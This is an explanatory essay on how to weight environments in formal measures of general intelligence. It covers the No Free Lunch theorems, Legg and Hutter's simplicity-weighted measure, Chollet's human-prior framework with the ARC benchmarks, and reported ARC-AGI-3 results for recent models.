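# Measuring intelligence against human priors or against the structure of the universe

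## Why a measure of intelligence must weight some environments above others

A measure of general intelligence gives an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, one number for how well it copes with many different environments. Psychologists measure human intelligence by giving people varied tests and looking for the factor that the scores share, but this method assumes that the test-takers are human. A measure for any agent needs a more abstract starting point. The best known comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which reduces many psychologists' definitions of intelligence to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

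Measuring intelligence across "a wide range" of environments is difficult because agents perform unevenly. An agent that can navigate a cluttered room may be hopeless at continuing a sequence of digits. Reducing its results to one number requires averaging them, and an average needs weights. Researchers disagree about whether those weights should come from human beings, the mathematics of computation, or physics.

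### The weighted sum

An environment here is anything an agent can act in that returns observations and rewards. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, an agent is a function from the history so far to probabilities for its next action, and an environment is a function from that history to probabilities for the next observation and reward. These definitions don't restrict how either one works internally. Because the rewards come from the environment, the goal is part of the environment too, so chess that rewards the loser is a different environment from ordinary chess.

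Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game of two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and receives 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 averages 0.5 per round, while an agent that always guesses 0 averages 0.25. A smarter agent would keep count of the results, in case the coins are biased.

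The value of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Since the exchange may go on forever, the total needs a bound. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) multiplies the reward at each step by a time weight. The time weights add up to 1, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. With these weights, the two coin players have values of 0.5 and 0.25. Legg and Hutter get the same range by allowing only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

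With values in hand, the measure is a weighted sum:

score(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all environments μ, V(μ, π) is the agent's value in μ, and w(μ) is the weight on μ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. The set of weights is the reference prior.

This form is very general. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study it under the name "weighted intelligence measure", with values that may run from −1 to 1, and treat Legg and Hutter's measure as the prototype. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines the generality of an AI model in the same way, as its expected performance over a probability distribution on tasks. Alexander and colleagues also prove that, under weak technical conditions, any such measure equals, up to a constant factor, performance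 in a single environment, so choosing a reference prior amounts to choosing one large test. This single environment begins by drawing another at random, according to the weights, and then behaves like it for the rest of the exchange.

Researchers have seriously defended three ways to weight environments. The human prior bases the weights on the assumptions people are born with about objects, agents, number and space. Chollet (2019) argues for testing on this basis in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The human prior is species-relative, because another species might start from other assumptions. The simplicity prior, which Legg and Hutter's measure uses, gives more weight to environments that shorter programs generate. The physical prior weights environments by how often, or how typically, they occur in the physical world. Hibbard leans toward it when he concludes that a useful measure depends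 on how its weighting "abstracts from our world". The simplicity and physical priors are both meant to be universe-relative, resting on something that would hold for any species.

### Two agents and two rankings

A small invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Agents H and S each act in three environments, with the values below.

| Environment | Value of H | Value of S | First weights | Second weights |
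|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among objects | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Predicting the output of a short program | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Finding a longest path | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the first weights, H scores 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.78 and S scores 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.53. Under the second, H scores 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.48 and S scores 0.10 + 0.56 + 0.05 = 0.71. H is therefore more intelligent by 0.25 on one reference prior and less intelligent by 0.23 on the other, though neither agent has changed. If the longest-path weight stays at 0.1, S overtakes H when the weight on navigation drops below 0.4875. A ranking holds under every choice of weights only if one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment, which is seldom true of agents with uneven abilities.

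H's profile has some basis in fact. Given a small number of points on a plane, people quickly find a near-shortest round trip, apparently because the task resembles navigation. They do badly when asked for the longest trip, and Chollet reports that they do worse than even the crude rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. A test therefore overstates human intelligence if it consists mostly of shortest-path problems and understates it if it consists mostly of longest-path problems.

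Weighting the three environments equally is neutral only if the list of environments is neutral. With equal weights, S leads H by 0.60 to 0.50. If we add two more navigation tasks on which each agent scores the same as on the first, and keep the weights equal, H leads by 0.66 to 0.56. An impartial average would have to include every environment, not just the ones someone selected.

Weighting all environments equally causes one mathematical problem if there are infinitely many of them and another if there are finitely many. Legg and Hutter sum over all environments that a computer could generate, of which there are infinitely many. If these all had the same weight, the total would be infinite for any positive weight, however small, and zero for a weight of zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. Hibbard points out that all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's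 score then comes from some finite number of environments.

With a finite collection equal weights are perfectly possible. The difficulty is what they do to the scores.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The classic result is about optimization, the search for a good point in a space of candidates. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a finite set of points and a function that assigns each point one of finitely many values. A search algorithm evaluates the function one point at a time, using the results so far to choose the next point. Wolpert and Macready prove that, averaged equally over all possible functions, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given sequence of values.

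Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, restate it in terms of performance. Let Y(f, m, a) be the sequence of values that algorithm a has seen after m looks at function f, let c be any rule that grades such a sequence with a number, and let δ(k, c) be 1 if the grade is exactly k and 0 otherwise. Then for any two algorithms a and b, and any k and m,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

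where both sums run over all functions f. In words, the number of functions on which a earns grade k equals the number on which b does. This is stronger than saying that the averages agree, because the whole spread of grades is the same.

The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The set of points and the set of values are both finite, as they are on any digital computer. In infinite and continuous settings *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that the result may or may not survive, depending on how one generalizes it.
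- Only looks at new points count. An algorithm that returns to an old point gains nothing and pays nothing.
- The grade depends only on the values seen, so running time is outside the theorem's scope.
- Every function has the same weight. (This condition turns out to be stricter than necessary.)

Algorithms that make random choices fall under the theorem too.

There are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. Suppose an algorithm looks at two points and succeeds if it sees at least one 1. An algorithm that always looks at the first two points succeeds on 12 of the 16 functions. So does one that always looks at the last two, and so does one that looks at the first point and uses its value to choose the next. But they do not all succeed on the same 12. If the only 1 is at the first point, the first algorithm finds it and the second misses it. *Empirical Evaluation of No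 Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) stresses that the theorem constrains average performance over the class but allows performance on individual problems to differ.

One odd consequence is that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that climbs toward high values does no better at finding a maximum than one that tries to descend. Similar theorems hold for learning from examples. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of cross-validation, which chooses among learning methods by testing each on data held back from its training. Averaged over all possible target functions, cross-validation performs no better than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that did worst on the held-back data.

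### Why the theorem holds

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain the reason with a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, using an example small enough to check by hand. A function assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a whole number in the same range. Someone has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0.

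Most people would say the value at 0 is 0. But sixteen points remain unseen, and each can take any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Fixing the value at 0 leaves fifteen free points, so each of the nineteen possible answers is consistent with 19¹⁵ of those functions, about 15 quintillion. A statistician who began by giving every function equal weight would therefore assign each answer a probability of 1/19 after the three observations, the same as before seeing any data.

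The same reasoning holds for numbers other than 19. If there are n points with k possible values each, and m points have been seen, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen point, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions take each possible value.

Wolpert and Macready's theorem follows in one more step, which is to count the functions that produce a particular sequence of m values for an algorithm that makes no random choices. The algorithm's first point is the same for every function. The first value in the sequence then determines its second point, the second value its third point, and so on. The sequence therefore appears exactly when the function has m specified values at m different points, which is true of k^(n−m) functions. That number is the same for every such algorithm. Repeated looks must not count, because if two of the m points were the same, the function would have fewer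 constraints to satisfy and the number would change.

One might still feel that the function f₁(x) = x deserves more credit than its rivals. Ebtekar and colleagues put it up against

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data just as well, and it gives 9 at 0. A standard reply from learning theory is that f₁ belongs to a small family, the straight lines, with only 19² = 361 members, whereas f₂ is one of 130,321 functions of degree at most three. A small family that fits the data is less likely to do so by luck. But f₂ belongs to small families as well. The functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also number 361, and f₂ is among them. That family looks contrived, and the straight lines do not, yet the sense that it is contrived is exactly the preference that needed a justification. Counting members cannot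 supply one. Nor, by a further application of the same count, can a record of past problems, which matters for priors that evolution or experience has shaped.

### The same result for intelligence measures

An environment is richer than a cost function because an agent's actions have consequences and the agent can return to a situation it has met before. Hibbard shows that a result like No Free Lunch still applies to a weighted sum over environments, under one extra condition. He published the result again in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

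Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines. Each has n internal states, starts in state 1, and follows a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every combination of state and action. He justifies the restriction to finite machines by citing an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information. He gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and the agent interacts with each for a fixed number of steps that depends on n. He also adds a No Repeating State Condition, under which a machine can never return to a state it has left, so each machine needs at least as many states as there are steps.

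Under these assumptions every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random, an agent that repeats one action forever and the most sophisticated learner anyone could build all score 0.5.

The proof pairs off environments. For a given state s and action a, the two machines in a pair have identical tables, except that taking a in s gives a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. Swapping a reward alters no transition, so if one machine satisfies the condition, the other does too. The agent can be in s only once, so until it takes a there, it has received the same observations and rewards from both machines and behaved the same way. The probability that it is in s and takes a at, say, the seventh step is therefore equal for the two machines, and the expected reward from this entry at that step, averaged over the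 pair, is half that probability. (With more than two possible rewards, each group contains one machine per reward, and the half is replaced by the average of the possible rewards.) Every machine of size n belongs to such a group for every choice of s and a, so adding up over all states and actions gives the average reward at the seventh step, and the same holds for every other step. The time weights add up to 1, so the total is also the average reward.

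The No Repeating State Condition matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose an environment has a single state and two buttons, each of which always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such environments, all weighted equally. An agent gets two presses, and both count equally. If it presses the left button twice, its average reward over the four environments is 0.5. If it starts with the left button and switches only after receiving 0, it scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.625. Learning helps even with equal weights, because the agent can return to a button whose behavior it already knows. The condition rules out such returns, just as counting only new points does in the optimization theorem.

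So equal weights give all agents the same score in Hibbard's class of environments, but not in every class. He admits that his condition that no state recurs may look artificial, but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always under way somewhere, so the complete state of the world never recurs. That seems right, but a world that never repeats itself exactly can still be full of near-repetitions, and people rely on them. Learning fails in Hibbard's model because he combines the condition with equal weights on all the tables that satisfy it, and in most of those tables what happens in one state has no bearing on what happens in the next. Hibbard reaches much the same conclusion, that a useful measure needs weights under which an agent can predict the future from the past.

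### What the theorems demand of a reference prior

Unequal weights do not always give one search algorithm an advantage over another. Igel and Toussaint showed that all search algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that take the same values equally often, but in different places, have equal weight. For example, of the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points, four contain a single 1. A weighting could put nine tenths of its total on those four, shared equally, and still give no algorithm an advantage, since within that group each algorithm needs 2.5 looks on average to find the 1. An algorithm benefits only from knowing something about where high values lie, not from knowing that they are rare. Hibbard's result also allows some unequal weights, since it holds however the weight is divided between larger and smaller machines.

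A weighting picked at random satisfies Igel and Toussaint's condition with probability zero, and even mild constraints on a domain rule it out, such as a limit on how steeply the value may change between neighboring points. This supports Chollet's reply to the theorem, which is that the tasks relevant to our universe do not follow a uniform distribution.

His reply establishes less than it may seem to, though. Wolpert and Macready insist that the mere existence of structure gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another; one has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. They argue that a search algorithm's expected performance has the same form as the weighted sum above: each problem's weight is multiplied by the algorithm's performance on that problem, and the products are added. An algorithm does well when it is, in their word, "aligned" with the weights. Averaged over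 all possible weightings, all algorithms again perform equally well. Wolpert adds that the theorems were never an argument for believing in a uniform distribution, and that a non-uniform world does not by itself show which algorithm to use.

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, express this trade-off as a conservation law. They define an algorithm's bias toward a target as its success rate minus that of blind sampling, so an algorithm with no bias toward a target finds it no more often than blind sampling does. For any fixed algorithm, the biases over all targets of a given size add up to zero, so success above chance on some targets is matched by an equal total shortfall on the others.

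A measure of intelligence must therefore give some tasks more weight than others, and must weight patterned tasks differently from their scrambled counterparts. Otherwise, in the settings these theorems cover, it cannot distinguish a learner from a coin-flipper. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly infers that no notion of general learning is independent of a distribution over tasks. But the theorems don't establish whether all distributions are equally good. They allow a reference prior that puts all its weight on tic-tac-toe, or one built to make f₂ a better guess than f₁. Any reason to prefer the human, simplicity or physical prior to these must come from outside the theorems.

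## Weighting tasks by the assumptions humans are born with

Since the No Free Lunch theorems don't determine which unequal weights to use, François Chollet, an AI researcher, starts from human beings. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that any measure of intelligence must specify the range of tasks it covers, which he calls its scope, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only scope we can usefully test at present. He built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from puzzles that are meant to require only the knowledge people are born with.

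### The argument for a human frame

Psychologists call the factor common to all tests of human ability *g*, and Chollet asks how general it is. If *g* is one instance of a universal intelligence, understanding the brain would largely complete AI research. If it is a broad ability that happens to suit human tasks, AI research has no such endpoint, and measures of AI must refer to those tasks. Chollet favors the second answer because the No Free Lunch theorem applies to whatever algorithm the brain runs as much as to any other.

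Existing tests can't reveal the limits of that range because test designers include only tasks that people can do and check the results against things people value, such as success at school.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people on a sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a physical *g*. That would not mean a fit person can handle any physical environment, since even the fittest would die on the surface of Venus or in interstellar space. Still, the body copes with far more than the East African savanna where it evolved, and people climb Everest and skydive. Chollet thinks the mind is similar. Evolution favored adaptability, which is why people can learn the piano and linear algebra, but they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or plan more than a few years ahead, and they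 fail at four-dimensional puzzles.

From this he infers that a single absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. He writes that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and that a system whose abilities didn't overlap with ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's measure, along with universal psychometrics, a research program that aims to place all kinds of agents on one scale. He grants that intelligence very unlike ours could exist and have value. But he argues that because human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can assess "at this time", a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

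These premises don't show that a human frame is necessary. If human ability is specialized, people would not score very high on a wider scale, but it doesn't follow that there is no wider scale. Chollet uses one in his own analogy when he writes that human bodies are unfit for nearly all of the universe by volume. He is weighting environments by the space they fill, which is a crude physical prior. A measure of intelligence also needs some scope, but that scope doesn't have to be the human one. His conclusion rests on the practical claim that we can't yet assess anything else, which makes a human frame sensible for now but not necessary.

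### Which assumptions a fair test holds fixed

No Free Lunch also explains Chollet's interest in what people know at birth. He thinks people can learn quickly because of their innate assumptions. These assumptions also complicate any comparison with machines, because a programmer can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge.

Some innate assumptions concern the body, such as the reflex that closes a newborn's hand around a finger. Chollet sets these sensorimotor priors aside as too specific to human anatomy. Other innate assumptions govern how people learn, such as the expectation that events have causes and that things change continuously in space and time. He doesn't control for these meta-learning priors because he thinks they are intelligence itself, which is what a test should measure. That leaves knowledge priors, which concern objects and events in the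 outside world. A machine without them would need extra experience to catch up with a baby, while having more of them would give it a head start. A fair test should therefore list the knowledge priors it assumes and use only tasks that require no other knowledge, which excludes tasks that depend on knowing about language, arrows, cats or chess.

Chollet admits that the line between learning strategies and knowledge is blurry. The brain's system for navigating in two dimensions could count as either. Where the line falls matters because the expectation of continuity is as much an assumption about physics as a way of learning. An agent adapted to a very different world might lack that expectation, and would count as less intelligent under Chollet's scheme for that reason.

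### Core knowledge and the dispute over its contents

Chollet takes his list of knowledge priors from core knowledge, a theory that the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues built largely on experiments with infants. According to the theory, human thought rests on a small set of systems for representing the world that are present from infancy. He adopts four:

- Objects: people expect an object to move as a connected whole, not to vanish or appear from nowhere, and to affect other objects only by touching them.
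- Agents: people expect some objects to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. If one moving shape keeps following another, we see a chase.
- Number: people can represent small numbers of things, whether they see or hear them, and can compare, add and subtract these numbers.
- Space: people represent distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet notes that evolution can encode in the genome only what stays stable for a very long time. He therefore expects little of our innate knowledge to be unique to humans, and thinks other primates share most of it. If he is right, measuring intelligence against human priors largely means measuring it against priors that other primates also have.

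Psychologists have never fully agreed on the list. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four systems in 2007 but considered a fifth, for social partners. In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke counts six: objects, places, numbers, geometric forms, agents and social beings.

Other researchers doubt that so much is innate. An infant who stares when a ball seems to pass through a wall has usually watched balls and walls for months, so the stare could reflect fast learning. Defenders of innate knowledge point to newly hatched chicks, which search sensibly for hidden objects even when experimenters have controlled everything the chicks have seen. The evidence for innate social knowledge is weaker. In a 2007 experiment, infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment in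 a study published in 2024, only about half of the infants who watched these scenes chose the helper, as they would by chance.

Chollet lists this uncertainty among ARC's weaknesses, and later descriptions of the test are more cautious than his. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes priors that are "either present at birth or acquired very early", while *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says children acquire them "typically before age four". This wording is easier to defend, and it works just as well for comparing people, which only requires that they all share the knowledge. But it changes the basis for the weights, because children learn a great deal about objects in four years, and what they all learn depends on the world they grow up in as well as on the minds they start with.

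The weighting also depends on how many innate systems are on the list. If humans are born with Spelke's proposed sixth system, which deals with social partners, ARC gives it no weight because it has no tasks about them.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks that involve uncertainty. In his formal version, the system trains on a task and then produces a "skill program", which handles the test without further help from the system. If the skill program is a chess engine, the intelligence belongs to whatever produced the engine.

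Most of the formula's terms are built from program lengths. H(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x with y as input. For a given task, S is the shortest program that performs well enough, and B is the system before any training.

- Priors, P, are the share of S that the untrained system already supplies: P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S).
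- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives. At each training step, one takes the amount by which the step's data shorten the description of S for the system as it stands at that moment. These amounts are added up and divided by H(S). If the system fails to absorb something and sees it again, it counts again.
- Generalization difficulty, GD, compares S with F, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples: GD = H(S | F, B) / H(S). It is zero if F is already good enough for the test.

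The intelligence of the system is then

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

The average runs over all tasks in the scope. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill θ, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that succeeds only some of the time loses credit. The factor ω is the value we place on reaching that level of skill at the task. (In a second version, the best skill the system can reach replaces the fixed threshold.)

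Suppose S is 100 bits long and the untrained system already supplies 20 of those bits, so P = 0.2. One learner absorbs all the relevant information the first time it appears and has E = 0.8. Another starts with the same priors but keeps missing relevant information, and has E = 1.8 by the time it succeeds. If GD is 0.3 for both, the fast learner scores 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.3 and the slow one scores 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.15, before multiplying by ω and θ. A machine with S built in would perform perfectly but score zero, because its GD is zero.

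The formula does not include Chollet's distinction between learning strategies and knowledge. Anything in the untrained system that shortens the description of S adds to P, whether it is a way of learning or a fact about objects.

Human interests enter the formula only through ω. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would set ω high for tasks that matter to humans and to zero for tasks irrelevant to human experience. ω corresponds to the reference prior in the weighted sum, and the efficiency ratio corresponds to the agent's value in an environment. With a different ω, the formula could measure intelligence for octopuses or for any physical environment.

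P, E and GD all depend on program length, which depends on the choice of universal computer. Chollet assumes a fixed one and notes that switching to another changes H by at most a constant. But P, E and GD are ratios, and when the solution S is short, the constant can be as large as the length of S, which is enough to change them substantially. For example, solutions to ARC puzzles would be much shorter on a computer with a built-in instruction for finding the objects in a picture than on one without it. So Chollet's measure, the leading case for a human frame, also needs a reference machine, as the simplicity prior does.

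No general procedure can compute H, so the formula guides the design of tests but can't be used to calculate scores directly. Chollet also thinks fully quantifying a system's priors is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and he designed ARC to try to make such comparisons possible.

### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC task shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average. Some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and must draw the second exactly, originally with three tries. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colors. The original collection had 1,000 tasks, most of them written by hand.

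In one of Chollet's examples, the answer is whichever object appears most often in the input. Suppose the new grid contains three blue corner pieces of three cells each and two red crosses of five cells each (I made up the colors and numbers).

- The object system groups touching cells of one color, so the solver sees five things instead of 19 colored cells.
- The spatial system lets the solver treat the corner pieces as the same shape, although they lie in different places.
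- The number system compares three with two.
- The solver copies a blue corner piece into the answer, relying again on the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves.

A solver without the first step might count cells, find ten red and nine blue, and draw a cross. This puzzle doesn't involve the agent system, but another of Chollet's examples does. In that one, a line turns at obstacles on its way to a target, and people naturally see the line as trying to get there. The agent system helps here, though Chollet concedes that one could probably solve ARC without it.

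Without any such assumptions, the demonstrations would be as worthless as the three observations in the example with 19 numbers.

Core knowledge alone doesn't determine the rule behind a puzzle, though. "Copy the most common object" and "copy the object nearest the top left corner" might both fit three demonstrations while using only the four systems. People usually agree with the puzzle's author about which rule is more natural. The ARC-solving program that Chollet sketches ranks the candidate rules by something like simplicity or likelihood, although he doubts that the simplest rule that fits will generalize well.

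Core knowledge determines which tasks may appear in the test, but not how they are weighted. Every task counts equally, so the weight on each kind of task depends on how many of that kind the authors wrote. Another team could start from the same four systems, write mostly counting puzzles, and rank the same agents differently.

### From puzzles to games

In 2019, Chollet listed all-or-nothing scoring and a lack of interaction among ARC's weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, addressed both in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players aren't told the rules or the goal. They see a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell.

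The designers again assume priors about objects, agents and elementary geometry. They add basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing, but do not list number. They exclude letters, digits, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also require each game to be new. In practice, they consider two games probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

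Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from how it chose them, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The same is true of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025. The foundation made sure that people could solve every task, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts a person's chance of solving a random one at 66%.

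ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a strong but representative human needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1%, and one that takes 20 earns 25%. The foundation caps each level's score slightly above the human level and gives later levels more weight than early ones. Every game counts equally, so the reference prior is 1/55 for each of the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models and zero for every other task. The action count stands in for experience in Chollet's formula.

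Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months:

| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

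The Opus 4.6 score was the best of four frontier models at launch. The July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the 79% for Fable 5.2 in his November review, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, from results the foundation released on December 4. Faisal also reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

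The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these if they are open to all customers and nobody developed them for the test. That seems reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But scores can then differ by 30 points depending on what counts as part of the agent, even when the weights on the games stay the same.

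### What a nearly perfect score means for a human prior

The foundation said a machine would beat ARC-AGI-3 when it matched human efficiency on games it had never seen. The best models now do this on the adapted setup, so choosing tasks that suit humans no longer gives humans an advantage on these games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

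The scores can't show how far a model surpasses humans, because the total is capped at 100%. The cap comes from the scoring, so one could remove it and keep counting moves in the same games, which would preserve the human prior.

Nobody has held the models' priors fixed, which is a harder problem. Under Chollet's rules, a system with more knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it, and models trained on much of the internet have far more knowledge than an infant. This extra knowledge doesn't always help. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%, mistook the new games for Tetris, Breakout and other familiar ones and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

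Practice on similar tasks is more of a threat to the measurement. The foundation believes that frontier models had effectively trained on the earlier ARC puzzles. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence, because the model used ARC's numerical color code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how much such practice can raise scores. A model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the first ARC but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes it harder to benefit from this kind of practice. Still, we can't tell from a score alone whether a system learns better or has practiced more on similar games, and that distinction matters a great deal in Chollet's formula.

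In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine able to solve ARC at a human level would have a scope close to that of human thought, because it would share our priors. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the old hope that progress in chess would bring broad intelligence. ARC Prize now holds that saturating ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove general intelligence, since the games are closed environments. A machine that shares our priors on a set of small games may still lack the scope of human thought.

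The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which Faisal says will test the invention of new ideas. The foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and humans, and ARC Prize sums up its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Human assumptions therefore determine which tasks are eligible, and the weaknesses of current machines help determine which of those get weight. This is a good way to find out what AI still can't do, but it changes the reference prior with each version, so a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 are not on the same scale.

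## Weighting environments by the length of their programs

ARC's weights depend on which puzzles its authors write. Legg and Hutter wanted weights that nobody has to choose, so that people, dogs, flies and chess programs could all be measured on one scale. *Universal Intelligence* includes every environment a computer could generate, and each environment's weight depends only on the length of the shortest program that generates it.

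### How the measure is built

Legg and Hutter include only computable rules, meaning those for which a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history so far. They would have liked to include every possible rule, but there are uncountably many, most have no finite description, and an agent would find little structure in them to learn. Computable rules can still involve chance. A program that prints a typical record of a million coin flips has to be about a million bits long, but a very short one can assign heads a probability of 1/2 on each flip. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the computable class.

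Computable environments can be put in a numbered list. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs μ's number on the reference machine. The weight on μ is 2^(−K(μ)), and the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within 1. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

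The halving comes from coin tosses. If we write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting one particular program of length l is 2^(−l). Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can't spell out two programs at once, and the weights add up to at most 1. (They generally add up to less. Dividing them all by their total gives a reference prior in the strict sense and changes no ranking.)

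Some scores are easy to guess. An agent that acts at random does badly. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess and the program for chess is fairly long. A simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action 10% of the time, beats Deep Blue because it picks up easy regularities in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the highest score. At each step it considers every computable environment, weights each one by 2^(−K(μ)) and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute K, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate Υ exactly.

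### The appeal to Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10. As in the example with 19 numbers, a more contrived polynomial also fits the data, but it gives 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. They conclude that a test should reward agents for using the razor, at least on average. Using it can still lead to a bad outcome in a particular case. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note, except that he shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player who infers from the first twelve notes that "yes" always wins will be shot, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive.

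This argument has a gap, because the razor is about choosing answers, whereas the environments in a test are questions. Hibbard points out that longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue for giving them more weight. He also notes that the weight can't keep increasing with length, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must shrink toward zero as the programs get longer. Some preference for shorter programs is therefore unavoidable in the long run, but the weight doesn't have to halve with each added bit, and the preference doesn't have to begin before programs are a million bits long.

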